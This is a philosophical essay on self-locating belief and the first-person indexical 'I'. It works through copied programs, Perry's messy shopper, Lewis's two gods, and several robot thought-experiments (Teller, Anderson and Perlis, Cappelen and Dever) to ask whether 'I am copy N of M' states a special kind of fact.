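The commenter sees nothing particularly strange about the predicate "the present state of the robot is copy N of M". An observer can check it by finding the machine and looking up its number in the operator's log, and the robot can check it by reading its own label. Before reading the label, the robot should be able to give the predicate a probability.

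Another participant under rwallace's post denied this last step, claiming that probability doesn't work with indexical uncertainty. In a separate LessWrong discussion, a commenter defended using probability this way with Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from a few requirements on consistent reasoning. The commenter gave the example of a person who doesn't know whether it is Monday or Tuesday. If the person could find out by looking outside, "it is Monday" is a meaningful event, and the theorem allows them to give it a probability that represents what they know. Jaynes based his robot's rules on the same theorem, so the argument fits this robot well. It supports giving "this is copy 1 of 2" a probability, but it doesn't establish that the probability must be one half.

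One might object that the commenter's phrase "present state" reintroduces self-location, since the operator's log lists two machines and doesn't mark either as the present one. The own-copy objective is open to the same objection because it refers to "the copy that is deciding".

Even simple instructions in the program refer to the machine that runs them. Both copies contain the instruction "add 1 to H", and each changes its own register when it runs the instruction. The code doesn't have to name the machine, because each processor works on the memory attached to it. The total objective can avoid self-reference by listing both registers by serial number. But A still has to know that the button is within its own reach before it can use that objective to decide whether to push.

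The robot's program has a self-locating element even though it anticipates nothing, so the robot doesn't show that self-location is dispensable. An observer can describe that element by saying that the processor in machine 1 changes the register in machine 1, and likewise for machine 2. From this description, the observer can predict everything that "add 1 to H" will do.

### The choices left to the designer

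The commenter finds it unsurprising that copying leaves the designer with a choice about how to program the robot, because designers face similar choices without copying. An action now may affect H later, by an amount that depends on H at that time. The commenter gives no example, but one might be a robot that can either gain 3 points today or double its score next week. If H will be 10 before the doubling, waiting adds 10 points. The laws of probability don't determine which date's score the designer should care about. The robot should take the 3 points if the designer cares about tonight's score, and wait if the designer cares about the score at the end of next week.

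That comparison works well for the choice between the own-copy and total objectives, which are different things to want, but less well for the credence that a copy should give to being A. Many philosophers think some credences are mistaken and wouldn't accept that a designer can choose one as freely as a date.

Another objection is that the robot example doesn't answer the original question. A person about to be copied asks what they should expect to see, and the commenter explains what a robot would do. A participant in a related LessWrong discussion similarly complained that people can use updateless decision theory, which does without anticipation, to decide what to do but not to predict what they will see next. Dai granted that this could be a disadvantage, but asked why it should matter to someone designing an AI, as long as the AI can decide what to do.

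Dai's answer seems adequate for a designer. The robot can also answer part of the person's question. Suppose a copy has restarted and is about to read its label. It will see an "A" if and only if it is A, so its probability of seeing an "A" must equal its credence that it is A. Dai makes this point about a version of the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver decides whether to exit at an intersection without knowing which one it is, and finds out just afterwards. For the restarted copy, "What will I see when I look?" is a question about where it is now, and it can use the answer to place bets.

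Before the copying, the robot knows that one successor will read "A" and the other will read "B". The total-objective robot doesn't need to know which to expect, because it adds up both registers. The own-copy robot needs a way to weight the two registers, which its designer has to supply.

People have no designer to supply their beliefs about copying. One LessWrong user wrote that if they were selfish and were told they had no chance of "continuing into" an uploaded version of themselves, they wouldn't bother to upload. Anyone who knew the user believed this could predict the refusal without deciding whether "continuing into" means anything. But someone considering an upload wants to know whether the belief is true, and they can't learn that from the prediction.

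The commenter could reply that once every successor's observations are known, there is no further fact for the belief to be about. That might be right, but the robot's ability to choose without knowing what to anticipate doesn't show it. The reply needs a separate argument, such as rwallace's argument from the 99 copies.

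## Whether "I am copy 3" states a special kind of fact

An operator installs five copies of a program on machines in five numbered rooms and gives each copy a complete description of the world, including every machine's serial number, room and contents. The copy in Room 3 then reads the number on its wall and prints "I am copy 3 of 5". It seems to have found something out, but the description already listed the machine in Room 3 as copy 3. Either a description this complete still leaves out some facts, or an agent can find something out without learning a new fact about the world.

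Perry and Lewis both thought an agent can do this. Their examples show what the copy in Room 3 was missing before it read the number, though they don't involve copying.

### The shopper and the two gods

In Perry's example, he follows a trail of sugar around a tall supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail gets thicker with each lap. Eventually he realises that he is the shopper, stops, and rearranges the sack in his own cart.

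A change in John Perry's beliefs explains why he stopped looking for the shopper with the torn sack, but it is hard to say which belief he gained. He already believed that this shopper was making a mess. The belief that "John Perry is making a mess" would explain his stopping only if he also believed that he was John Perry. A more detailed description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi", has the same problem. He could also have been wrong that the description fit him, having forgotten that he had shaved and that he had gone to a different shop, and still have been right that he was making a mess.

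Pointing doesn't help either. Suppose Perry sees himself in a mirror at the end of the aisle and takes the reflection for someone else. He can point at it and truly say "He is making a mess". He now has a belief about John Perry that doesn't depend on any description, but it only makes him walk faster to catch up with the man he sees.

Lewis imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of their world equally well, and so cannot tell from what they see where they are.

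The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two arguments in cases like these. Both concern propositions that are true or false of a whole world. If two people in the same world believe the same proposition, they are both right or both wrong. The argument from ignorance fits the gods best:

1. Each god is ignorant of something, so a full account of belief must include some state that he is not in.
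2. Each god already believes every true proposition, and failing to believe a false one isn't ignorance. The missing state is therefore not belief in a proposition.
3. So an account that treats every belief as belief in a proposition is incomplete.

One could deny that the gods' situation is possible, and according to the encyclopedia, intuitions about such odd cases may be a poor basis for a theory. In more realistic cases, people usually have a description they believe fits only them. Rudolf Lingens, Perry's amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, might think of himself as the bearded man in a plaid shirt reading a biography of Lingens, and he would no longer be lost if he learned where that man is.

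Exact copies are a cleaner case than Lingens because, until a copy reads its number, any description it can give of itself from its memory and inputs fits the others equally well. They are also less fanciful than the gods, since copying a program is an ordinary operation.

The argument from difference starts from behaviour. In another of Perry's examples, a bear attacks one of two hikers, named John and David in the encyclopedia. John, who is under attack, curls up into a ball, while David runs for help.

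1. John and David differ in some belief that helps to explain why they act differently.
2. They agree on every relevant proposition, including that the bear is attacking John and isn't attacking David.
3. So people can differ in their beliefs without differing in which propositions they believe.

This argument applies to two restarted copies only once they have read their numbers, because until then they don't differ in anything they believe or do. If both have the earlier instruction that the copy in Room 1 should open the left-hand door, only one of them acts on it after reading its number, though both still accept the same complete description.

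The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that a difference in belief explains the difference in action. According to the encyclopedia, they attribute it to a difference in ability, as when a man with burning trousers and an onlooker both want him to drop and roll, but only he can directly make that happen. This could explain why John and David act differently. It is less convincing for the copy in Room 1, which was able to open the left-hand door before it read the number but didn't. Perry, too, was able to straighten his sack on any of his laps.

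Another objection is that these are familiar puzzles about names. Someone can believe that Clark Kent is making a mess without believing that Superman is, although they are the same man. A theory that handles two names for one person might also handle "Perry" and "I". The encyclopedia's reply is that "I" would still be a distinctive way of thinking about someone, because neither a description nor pointing can replace it. The case of the copies supports this reply. A person who is confused about Superman can learn from a complete description that the reporter and the man in the cape are the same. Both copies have a complete description, but neither can work out from the description which machine it is.

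### Three answers without extra facts

Lewis treats the objects of belief as properties rather than propositions. On his account, someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone self-ascribes the property of living in a world where it does. Everyone in a given world either has that property or lacks it, so it corresponds to a proposition. The property of living on the tallest mountain corresponds to no proposition, because one god has it and the other god in the same world doesn't. Each god lacks a correct self-ascription of this second kind.

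Centred worlds model the same idea. The property of being in Room 1 corresponds to the set of centred worlds whose marked individual is in Room 1 at the marked time. A copy that learns its room number rules out one of the two centred worlds it had considered possible, but it doesn't rule out any possible world.

If the program prints "1" before it reads anything, and the printout expresses what it believes, both copies ascribe to themselves the property of being in Room 1, but only one has it. Lewis treats Heimson, a madman who thinks he is David Hume, in the same way. Heimson and Hume have the same belief, but only Hume has the property they both ascribe to themselves. Lewis holds that people whose heads are in the same state believe the same things, because the point of describing beliefs is to explain what they cause. This view fits copied programs, since two machines with the same memory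 will respond to the same input in the same way.

In a course handout, Holton (2005) separates two steps in this proposal. First, the content of a belief becomes a property. Second, the first-person element moves from the content to the relation of self-ascription. "Being in Room 1" is therefore an ordinary property that an observer can also ascribe to the machine, but only the copy in Room 1 can correctly *self*-ascribe it.

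On Lewis's view, the complete description leaves out nothing about the world. Similarly, a map that lacks only the "you are here" arrow still represents the countryside accurately, unlike one that omits the railways.

Perry keeps ordinary propositions but separates what someone believes from the state they are in when they believe it. He imagines giving a true-or-false exam to lost campers in different parts of a wilderness. Campers who mark "This is Gilmore Lake" as true are all in the same belief state, and if they have the same guidebook and want to leave, they will set off in the same way. But they don't all believe the same thing, because "this" refers to different lakes depending on where each camper is.

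A program that prints "I am in Room 1" puts both copies in the same belief state. For the copy in Room 1, that state amounts to believing that machine 1 is in Room 1, which it already believed from the description. For the copy in Room 2, it amounts to believing that machine 2 is in Room 1. This contradicts the description in its memory, but the copy can't detect the contradiction because it doesn't know that it is machine 2.

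When the copy in Room 1 reads its number, it starts holding an existing belief in a new way, which changes how it acts. Any observer can believe that machine 1 is in Room 1, and any copy can be in the state that leads it to print "I am in Room 1", but only machine 1 can have that belief by being in that state. Perry calls this limit on access "metaphysically benign", since it requires no private facts.

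The belief state doesn't have to contain a word like "I". In one of Perry's cases, a professor suddenly gets up because she realises that her meeting is starting now. *Are There Essential Indexicals?* rejects the reading that she needed a mental equivalent of the word "now" to have that belief. The indexical is essential to the explanation of why she moved, but that explanation leaves open how her brain represents the time.

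Lewis grants that Perry's account works as well as his own but finds it more complicated than necessary. But Perry's account makes agreement easier to describe. If Heimson convinces his psychiatrist that he is Hume, the two of them agree about Heimson, although the psychiatrist doesn't think that he himself is Hume. Similarly, an observer who says "Machine 1 is in Room 1" agrees with a copy that correctly says "I am in Room 1". Lewis has to reconstruct this agreement from properties the observer self-ascribes, such as looking at a machine in Room 1. The choice between the two accounts doesn't affect what anyone should expect a copied program to print.

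Robert Stalnaker wants to keep the view that people believe only propositions. Philosophers have found his position difficult to interpret, and in *Stalnaker on self-location II*, Schwarz withdraws an interpretation he published in 2008 and offers a new one. Roughly, Stalnaker holds that someone who doesn't know who or where they are also doesn't know which possible world is actual. On this view, if the copy in Room 1 doesn't know which room it is in, there must be another world, *v*, that it can't rule out, where the same rooms contain the same machines but the two thinkers have traded places.

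Lewis considered an answer of this kind for the gods and rejected it. Suppose there is a second world just like theirs except that the two gods have traded places, and the god on the tallest mountain knows he isn't in that world. He may still not know which of the two mountains in his own world he lives on. He knows the proposition he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain", but he doesn't know that his sentence expresses it, because the same words from the other god would express a different proposition.

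A defender of Stalnaker can deny that Lewis has described a possible god. On this view, a god who could tell the two worlds apart would already know which god he was, because the worlds differ only in who is where. This answers Lewis's argument but requires accepting that worlds can differ only in which individual is which. Philosophers call this bare identity a *haecceity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Stalnaker concedes that he needs haecceities to explain how people communicate beliefs about themselves.

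The drawback is especially clear with the copies. The operator told both programs which serial number was in which room, so *w* and *v* can't differ in where the hardware is. The machines print the same things in the same rooms in both worlds, and no observation could distinguish the two worlds. Saying that the copy doesn't know which machine is having "this very thought" doesn't remove the need for *v*, because the description already lists a thought in machine 1 and an exactly similar thought in machine 2, and the copy still has to ask which of those is "this" one. Stalnaker's answer adds nothing to any single world, but it needs more worlds than Lewis's or Perry's does.

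### First-personal facts

Other philosophers conclude from these examples that a complete description leaves out some facts. Perry discusses a version of this view in which "I am making a mess" expresses a proposition that only he can express. He admits that he has no decisive argument against such propositions, or against a universe full of private perspectives. He rejects them because he believes in only one common world and thinks his examples can be explained without anything more.

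The philosopher Benj Hellie asked why, of all the subjects of experience there are, the experiences of this one, Benj Hellie, are the "live" ones. He called this the vertiginous question. A full account of every person's brain and experiences would include Hellie's, but it wouldn't mark his experiences as the live ones.

Caspar Hare defends a view on which there are special facts of this kind. He calls it egocentric presentism, by analogy with the view that only present things exist. On Hare's view, other people have experiences, but only one person's are *present*, in a sense that isn't relative to anyone. The view is appealing partly because it makes sense of self-concern. Suppose two copies of a person know that the operator will hurt the one in Room 2, but neither knows which room it is in. A copy that learns it is in Room 1 will be relieved, although it has learned nothing new about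 how much pain there will be or where. If there is a further fact that the pain won't be present, the copy's relief is a response to that fact.

Christian List gives a more general argument, which can be restated for a conscious copy in Room 1. A fact is *third-personal* if someone can state it fully without words such as "I" and "now".

1. When the copy reads its number and thinks "I am in Room 1", it learns a truth.
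2. All the third-personal facts are compatible with its having turned out to be in Room 2 instead.
3. If the third-personal facts leave a truth open, some other fact must settle it.
4. So there are first-personal facts in addition to the third-personal ones.

List takes the physical facts to be third-personal and concludes that they don't settle everything about conscious experience. His argument is probably the best one for first-personal facts, because it relies on the same ignorance that persuaded Lewis and Perry and requires only that truths depend on facts.

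Lewis would deny that some other fact must settle the truth. The third-personal facts leave open whether a thinker in *w* is in Room 1 because *w* contains two thinkers, but they settle the answer for each of them. Similarly, a complete timetable doesn't settle whether it is noon, and nobody needs to add an entry to it when noon arrives. This comparison won't persuade everyone, since some philosophers think the passing of time does involve further facts, and Hare models his view on theirs.

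First-personal facts are also hard to reconcile with the existence of more than one subject. List identifies four attractive claims that can't all be true, though any three are consistent: there are first-personal facts, more than one subject has them, reality doesn't consist of fragments that contradict each other, and there is only one world. List has explored giving up the last claim, so that each conscious subject has their own first-personal world, and all these worlds share the same third-personal facts. Two conscious copies would then have two such worlds. These would be much like Lewis's two centred worlds, except that List treats first-personal worlds as part of reality, while Lewis uses centred worlds to represent beliefs.

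Hellie asks why his experiences are the live ones. A simple reply is that the question is trivial, because his experiences are live for him by virtue of being his. Likewise, if the copy in Room 1 asks "Why am I the one in Room 1?", the answer is that the machine in Room 1 asked the question. The same kind of answer applies to the copy in Room 2.

Hellie thinks this leaves something out, because he asked why his experiences are live, not why they are live for Hellie. Calling the question trivial answers it only if being live always means being live for somebody, which Hellie and Hare dispute.

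Copying is a harder problem for these views than the charge of triviality. Before they read their numbers, two conscious copies think "My experiences are the live ones" for the same reasons. If liveness isn't relative to anyone and only one copy has it, the other copy is mistaken, and neither has any evidence about which of them is mistaken. The copy whose experiences are live would have had the same thought even if they weren't. List avoids this result by holding that each copy is right in its own first-personal world. But "live in copy 1's world" then means something very close to "live for copy 1", which was the trivial answer.

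It is also hard to explain what the copy in Room 3 found out by appeal to first-personal facts about experience. Two programs with no experiences would also have a complete description, be unable to say which room they were in, and change their behaviour after reading a number. Such facts can't explain this, because the programs have none. A defender can accept this and say that a conscious copy learns something more. That may be true, but the printed sentence "I am copy 3 of 5" doesn't support it.

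### Nolipsism

In *So You Think You Exist?*, Ismael and Pollock (2006) consider the opposite extreme, *nolipsism*, the view that there are no selves and the word "I" refers to nothing. They reach it by asking what a designer would have to build into a robot for it to reason about as wide a range of goals as a person can.

They argue that the robot would need a symbol that works like "I" to connect its goals with its beliefs about what it can do, and both with the effects of its own movements. A designer could try to use a description instead, such as "the first type 17 robot constructed", but this would work only while the description fitted the robot. If the robot located everything it perceived relative to the thing described, and then discovered that nothing fitted the description, it would lose its grounds for all its perceptual beliefs.

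Copying shows the same weakness more simply. If the program refers to itself as "the machine in Room 1" and is then copied to a machine in Room 2, the Room 2 machine will plan for the wrong machine. A symbol with no descriptive content avoids this error, as the instruction "add 1 to H" did for the copied robot.

Ismael and Pollock then ask what the symbol refers to. Their sceptical argument runs roughly as follows:

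1. If the symbol refers to anything, its role in the robot's reasoning and the robot's situation in the world must determine what.
2. These don't determine any physical thing.
3. The designer put nothing non-physical into the robot, and supposing that something non-physical got in would explain nothing about what it does.
4. So the symbol refers to nothing, and when the robot concludes "I exist", it is wrong.

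To show that no physical thing is determined, they imagine a robot with cameras fixed in the corners of a room, electronics on the ceiling and hands on carts. Every night somebody replaces the hands. The robot remembers making plans before the change and carries them out afterwards, so it doesn't identify itself with its hands. It needs no belief about where it is, and no obvious boundary separates its parts from the equipment that supports it, such as the power plant. They also imagine a creature with eyes on long stalks that takes itself to be at the focal point of its vision, where there may be only air.

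The argument also applies to people if their reasoning uses "I" in the same way. Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" doesn't refute it, because the robot could go through the same steps and reach a false conclusion. Ismael and Pollock don't endorse nolipsism, however. They think the case for it is strong, but that the rules of human reasoning prevent anyone from rationally accepting "I do not exist". They end by saying they don't know what to conclude.

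The constructive half of their paper is more convincing than the sceptical half. They compare "I" to the moving pointer on a satellite navigation map, which could refer to itself, the device or the device's location. They say any of these would do and users may choose by convention. If so, a designer may also stipulate that a program's "I" refers to the machine that runs it. Even if a symbol could refer to any of several things, it doesn't follow that it refers to none of them.

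It usually makes no difference whether "I" in "I am in Room 1" refers to the processor, the metal case or the running program, because all three are in the same room. The choice matters for something like the robot with its electronics on the ceiling and its hands elsewhere. If its processor were in Room 1 and its hands in Room 2, "I am in Room 1" might have no definite truth value until somebody chose a convention for what "I" refers to.

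The robot example weakens one motive for believing in first-personal facts, even if we reject its sceptical conclusion. Ismael and Pollock argue that a sufficiently intelligent robot would conclude that it was something other than its body because of how its symbol for itself worked, whether or not the conclusion was true. A person's conviction that a complete physical description leaves them out may have a similar cause. If so, it is weak evidence for a further fact.

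### What "copy N of M" requires

As with the copied robot, an observer can use the operator's log to check whether the predicate "is copy 3 of 5" is true of a given copy. The log needs rules for numbering the copies, especially if the operator made all five at once. Serial numbers and house numbers need similar rules, and nobody thinks they describe a special kind of fact. The disagreement is about whether a copy states a special kind of fact when it applies the predicate to itself.

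| View | What one must grant for "I am copy 3 of 5" to be an ordinary predication |
| --- | --- |
| Lewis | Ascribing a property to oneself differs from believing a proposition, but needs no extra fact |
| Perry | Two copies in the same state can believe different things, and a copy can find something out by holding an old belief in a new way |
| Stalnaker | Two worlds can differ only in which thinker is which |
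| Hare and List | The sentence reports only the copy's number, and any first-personal fact is a separate matter |
| Nolipsism | A designer may stipulate that "I" refers to the machine that produces it; otherwise there is nothing for the predicate to apply to |

Lewis's and Perry's accounts require concessions that are easiest to make for a program, because an observer can explain self-ascription by looking at how the machine uses its memory. Suppose each copy has a memory slot that starts out blank, and the program uses the number in that slot to choose a door. When the copy in Room 3 reads the number on its wall, it writes "3" in the slot and opens the third door. The complete description was already in memory, but nothing in that description had filled the slot. On Lewis's account, the copy now ascribes to itself the property of being in Room 3. On Perry's, it has entered a new belief state.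 An observer can determine whether the copy is right by checking the slot and the room, and needs no further fact.

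## Acting on facts about oneself without the word "I"

The memory slot that sends the copy in Room 3 through the third door contains a number and no pronoun. Perry's shopper, however, seemed to need the thought "I am making a mess" before he would straighten his sack. If machines can produce the same kind of behaviour using names and numbers, behaviour gives us less reason to think that "I" is indispensable. Several philosophers have designed such machines on paper. They didn't have copying in mind, though, and a robot that relies on its own name may fail when a second robot has the same name.

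### Robots that stamp their feet

Teller's *Robots, Action, and the Essential Indexical* describes robots that move on a grid of squares labelled A1, A2, B1 and so on. Mirrors surround the grid, so every robot can see all the robots, including itself. No two robots have the same colour. Each has a perceptual module that describes the scene in the third person, an action module that carries out instructions, and a deliberation module that gives instructions to the other two. Two modules belong to the same robot if a wire connects them.

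Orders such as "Red robot: move to B5" appear on a message board, one at a time. Every robot reads every order, so each has to work out whether to obey.

One method uses an *identification register*, which Teller takes from the philosopher Huw Price. This is a place in memory that stores the robot's colour, so the red robot's register contains "red". When an order arrives, the deliberation module compares the colour in the order with the colour in the register, and the robot obeys if they match.

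The other method needs no stored name. The deliberation module sends the action module a command to stamp the robot's feet. It then queries the perceptual module for the colour of the robot that has just stamped. If the report is "red" and the order is for the red robot, the deliberation module carries out the order.

Either method also handles the messy shopper case. Suppose the board shows that the red robot is trailing sugar from a torn bag. Every robot receives this fact in the same third-person form, then checks its register or stamps its feet. Only the red robot finds a match, so only it starts its bag-patching routine, and it does so without representing anything like "I am the red robot".

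Foot-stamping can also guide movement. If the red robot is ordered to go to the green robot's square, it sees that the green robot is on F11, stamps, and sees a red robot stamping on B5. It can then calculate a path of six squares forward and four to the right. Two sets of coordinates are enough in this case, given how the robot is built, although some philosophers have claimed that an agent can't reach a target without thinking of it as "*that* robot".

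Teller uses the robots against an argument for what he calls "non-objective" facts:

1. Every objective fact can be put in the third person.
2. The messy shopper case involves information about facts that can't be put in the third person.
3. So some facts are not objective.

The robots undermine premise 2 because they use only third-person information to do what the shopper does. Teller sees no reason to think that people work this way. But the argument's claim is that third-person information couldn't be enough, so one possible mechanism answers it. This reply works against anyone whose evidence for premise 2 is the shopper's behaviour. It doesn't affect List's argument, which starts from what a conscious copy learns and doesn't depend on what the copy does.

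One could object that robots don't really act. Teller replies that this objection needs a separate argument, since using the shopper's case to support it would assume the conclusion. He adds that a robot can act on its designer's behalf, so it really acts when it patches the bag. The second reply is weaker, because the designer presumably thinks in terms of "I", and an opponent could say that the robot's action depends on that.

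Another problem with the foot-stamping method is that it works only if the robots take turns. Teller assumes that only one robot moves at a time, because the board shows one order and only one robot carries it out. But every robot has to stamp to find out whether the order is meant for it. If they all read the board at the same moment, they all stamp, and each perceptual module detects a whole grid of stamping robots. Taking turns is easy to arrange for different robots, but harder for exact copies.

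### The robot that couldn't find "I"

In *The roots of self-awareness*, Anderson and Perlis (2005) ask what would get a leaking robot to take itself, rather than some other robot, to the repair shop. Their robot, JP-B4, has a rule that anything leaking oil needs repair, and another that anything needing repair should go to the shop if it isn't already there. To take something there, JP-B4 finds it, grabs it and tows it.

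If "I" is just another name in JP-B4's memory, the belief "I am leaking oil" will make the robot look for something called I, and it will probably report that it is "unable to find I". The designer can fix the routine by adding a special case: if the name is "JP-B4", drive to the shop, and otherwise find, grab and tow. The robot will then go for repair when it believes "JP-B4 is leaking oil", but still not when it believes "I am leaking oil".

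Anderson and Perlis then suppose that JP-B4 has perfect grammar. When its memory contains "JP-B4 is leaking oil", it says "I am leaking oil", and when somebody else says "I", it interprets the word as referring to the speaker. The word now has all its usual linguistic properties, but it cannot move the robot. That takes a symbol with the right connections to the robot's motors, which in this case is "JP-B4".

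On their definition, the token "JP-B4" is a self-representation for JP-B4 if it meets three conditions:

1. JP-B4 represents with the token.
2. The token represents JP-B4.
3. Whenever JP-B4 sets out to do something to an object, and the token is its name for that object, JP-B4 in fact does it to JP-B4.

Perry's description "the only bearded philosopher in the market" meets the first two conditions, since Perry uses it and it fits him. It fails the third, because an intention to stop the bearded philosopher would send Perry further down the aisle. Anderson and Perlis mention a similar failure that they heard about from a rehabilitation centre. Some patients with brain damage apply cream to the mirror when they try to put it on their own faces.

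The third condition doesn't explain how information about a leak gets stored under the right name. JP-B4 may see oil running down a robot's torso, but nothing in the image identifies the torso as JP-B4's. Anderson and Perlis suggest that the designer can build in this connection. If the robot measures the position of everything it sees from its own position, one object will always contain the zero point of its map, and a simple rule can label that object "JP-B4".

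This rule fails for a camera on a movable arm unless the robot knows where the arm is, so robots also need sensors in their joints. A joint sensor measures only one body, so the designer can have it store every reading under that robot's name, "JP-B4". The sensor does this whatever else the robot believes, so JP-B4 doesn't have to judge whether a reading is about itself.

### Explaining actions without "I"

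Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action without the First Person Perspective*, make a more general claim. Their opponents hold that an explanation of an action is always incomplete if it includes only third-person beliefs and desires. Cappelen and Dever's example is François, who ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. The usual explanation includes the beliefs "I am François" and "I am about to be shot". Theirs leaves those out:

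- François believes that François is about to be shot.
- He wants François not to be shot.
- He believes that if François ducks under the table, François won't be shot.
- François ducks under the table.

In another example, Herman believes that Nora is in danger and that closing the door will make her safe. He doesn't want her to get hurt, so he closes the door. None of these beliefs or desires mentions Herman.

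A bystander could have the same beliefs and desires as François and not duck. Cappelen and Dever explain this by a difference in what the two are able to do. Their 2013 book *The Inessential Indexical* develops the idea as an *action inventory model*, in which people form third-person intentions of all sorts, such as "François ducks under the table", and each person has an inventory of actions they can perform. If an intention matches an action in the inventory, the person acts. Otherwise the intention has no effect. "François ducks under the table" is in François's inventory but not in the bystander's.

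They now say that the model was only meant to show that action without "I"-thoughts is possible. Their opponents' claim covers every possible action, so one successful example would refute it, and they offer several others. A helpful god could see what François believes and wants and send him under the table without waiting for him to think "I am François". An absent-minded chief executive could say "Beer!" and rely on assistants to locate both the beer and him. Robbie the Robot has a map with coordinates measured from the centre of the earth, on which Robbie is one of many objects and is labelled R. To put a book on a table, Robbie finds the book nearest to R and makes movements that close the gap between them.

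Cappelen and Dever answer three critics. Stephan Torre objects that a difference in ability can't fully explain why the man with the burning trousers and the onlooker act differently. Call the man David and the onlooker Susan. Suppose that, without her knowledge, Susan's neurons are wirelessly linked to the part of David's brain that controls his movements, so that she too could make him stop, drop and roll. She has the same third-person beliefs and desires as David and can now bring about the same action, but she runs for a fire extinguisher.

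Cappelen and Dever accept that this could happen, but argue that first-person beliefs don't explain it either. People sometimes do things they don't believe they can do, like a runner who finishes an ultramarathon after concluding that she can't. Suppose David doesn't believe he can stop, drop and roll, but does it anyway. They say that David and Susan now match in all their beliefs, including those about themselves, and still act differently.

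This seems wrong, because David still believes that his own trousers are on fire, and Susan doesn't believe that about hers. A better example is their race between two people who could each run or skip. Neither believes they can do either, but one runs and the other skips, out of habit. This shows that some differences in action don't come from differences in belief, but not that the difference between David and Susan is one of them.

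Dilip Ninan's objection uses Perry's example of a bear attacking one of two hikers. Cappelen and Dever can say that only the hiker under attack is able to perform the action "the hiker under attack curls up". But both hikers are able to curl up, and Ninan asks why only one does. He assumes that, other things being equal, people with the same beliefs and desires will do the same things.

Cappelen and Dever reply that this depends on what counts as doing the same thing. Nobody expects two people with the same beliefs to perform equally dangerous actions, for instance, since one of them may be in a more dangerous place. They think their own way of classifying actions gives enough regularity for everyday explanations. They also say they can get nearly the pattern Ninan wants by comparing people's beliefs with the mention of the agent removed. Someone who is A and believes "A is under attack"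 would then match someone who is B and believes "B is under attack", and both would curl up.

This concedes a good deal, because removing the agent from the belief leaves the property of being under attack, and grouping people by the properties they believe they have is very close to Lewis's account. Ninan is in any case more interested in what people believe than in how they act. He cares whether agency requires beliefs about oneself only as it bears on whether such beliefs are a special problem for traditional theories of belief.

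José Luis Bermúdez argues that an explanation is incomplete if someone could have every belief and desire in it and still not act. François could have all the listed beliefs and desires but stay in his chair because he thinks he is somebody else. The same could happen with any explanation that refers to the agent by name.

Cappelen and Dever point out that the explanation of why Herman closed the door doesn't refer to Herman, so a mistake about who he is wouldn't matter. They also argue that explanations only have to work in normal conditions. Alex picks up a glass because she is thirsty and believes there is water in it. She wouldn't pick it up if she believed that doing so would cause the torture of everyone on earth, but an explanation of why she picked it up can leave out torture.

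This reply works well for people, who are seldom wrong about who they are, but much less well for copies. Cappelen and Dever say that what counts as normal depends on the kind of agent whose actions we want to explain. For a program that has just restarted in one of two identical rooms, it is normal not to know which machine it is on.

Another argument concerns intentions rather than beliefs. *Impersonal Intentions* attributes to Matthew Babb the view that acting intentionally always involves an intention, and that every intention is about the agent who has it, thought of as "I". The paper responds with two models on which some intentions are not about the agent in this way. Teller's robots would also be a problem for Babb's view if what they do counts as intentional, since the instruction "Stamp feet!" doesn't mention whose feet.

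### Is the wiring just "I" under another name?

An opponent could accept all these machines and say that each has an "I" that its designer represented differently. The instruction "Stamp feet!" reaches the red robot's feet because a wire runs to them. The deliberation module then compares the order with the colour of the robot that stamped. If somebody connected the wire to the green robot's feet, the red robot would start obeying the green robot's orders. So the wire functions much like "I" in "I am the red robot".

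Teller largely agrees. He says that a robot's architecture can serve the same kind of function as indexicals, and he credits the idea to Jenann Ismael, who also co-wrote the paper on nolipsism. He argues that a wire is an ordinary part of the world, so if a wire can serve this function, the shopper's behaviour is no evidence for non-objective facts.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan reached a similar position by imagining creatures who each have a special name for themselves. John uses "JP" in all his thoughts about himself as himself, and in no others, while David uses "DL" the same way. Their language might have no indexicals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this shows that beliefs about oneself don't require indexicals, not that there are no such beliefs. JP-B4's name for itself works the same way, and Anderson and Perlis present it as an account of what self-representation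 is, not as a way to do without it.

Cappelen and Dever make the stronger claim that Robbie doesn't know which object he is, because R is just one more label on his map. But the program uses R differently from the other labels. It measures the distance from R to the book and turns Robbie's wheels to reduce it. If the programmer had used a parked car's label by mistake, Robbie would turn his wheels and the car's distance from the book on the map would stay the same. For movement, at least, R meets Anderson and Perlis's third condition.

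Cappelen and Dever would say that if a "first-personal" belief is just whatever kind of belief leads to action, then their opponents are right by definition and the claim is uninteresting. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the third condition, which both "the only bearded philosopher in the market" and JP-B4's "I" fail. The condition describes something a designer can get right or wrong.

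I think the wiring does serve part of the function of "I", but this isn't a problem for Teller, who only needed to show that nothing extra was required. Whether to say that the robots have first-person beliefs is then mostly a choice of words.

It is more useful for a designer to ask which part of the machine distinguishes "me" from "the others", because copying may or may not duplicate that part.

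### The same machines, copied

Suppose an operator copies the red robot's memory into an identical red body on another square. Both registers now contain "red". When the board displays "Red robot: move to B5", both robots head for B5 and collide. When the board shows that the red robot is spilling sugar, both start patching their bags, though only one bag is torn.

If the operator copies the red robot's memory into the green robot's body, the register is wrong, just as a program is wrong if it still calls itself "the machine in Room 1" after moving to Room 2. Foot-stamping avoids this error because the program gets the colour from its body each time, not from memory. The copied program stamps, sees a green robot stamping, and obeys the orders for the green robot.

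Colour can't distinguish two red robots, but the board could address them by their squares instead. To find its own square, each robot would stamp and look for the square where a robot was stamping. However, exact copies that start at the same moment also stamp at the same moment. Each perceptual module therefore reports red robots stamping on B5 and D2, and neither deliberation module can determine which square its robot is on.

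The two robots see the grid from different places, so their camera images differ. Teller's perceptual module loses this difference when it turns both images into the same third-person description. JP-B4's rule, which labels whatever object is at the zero point of the map, would preserve the difference.

In other respects, JP-B4 still works well after it is copied. Both machines use the name "JP-B4", but each body's joint sensors report only to that body's memory. If one machine detects a leak in its own elbow, it drives to the shop and the other stays where it is. In each machine, the name now refers to that machine's own body, just as "I" would. In effect, copying has turned a proper name into an indexical without any change to the program.

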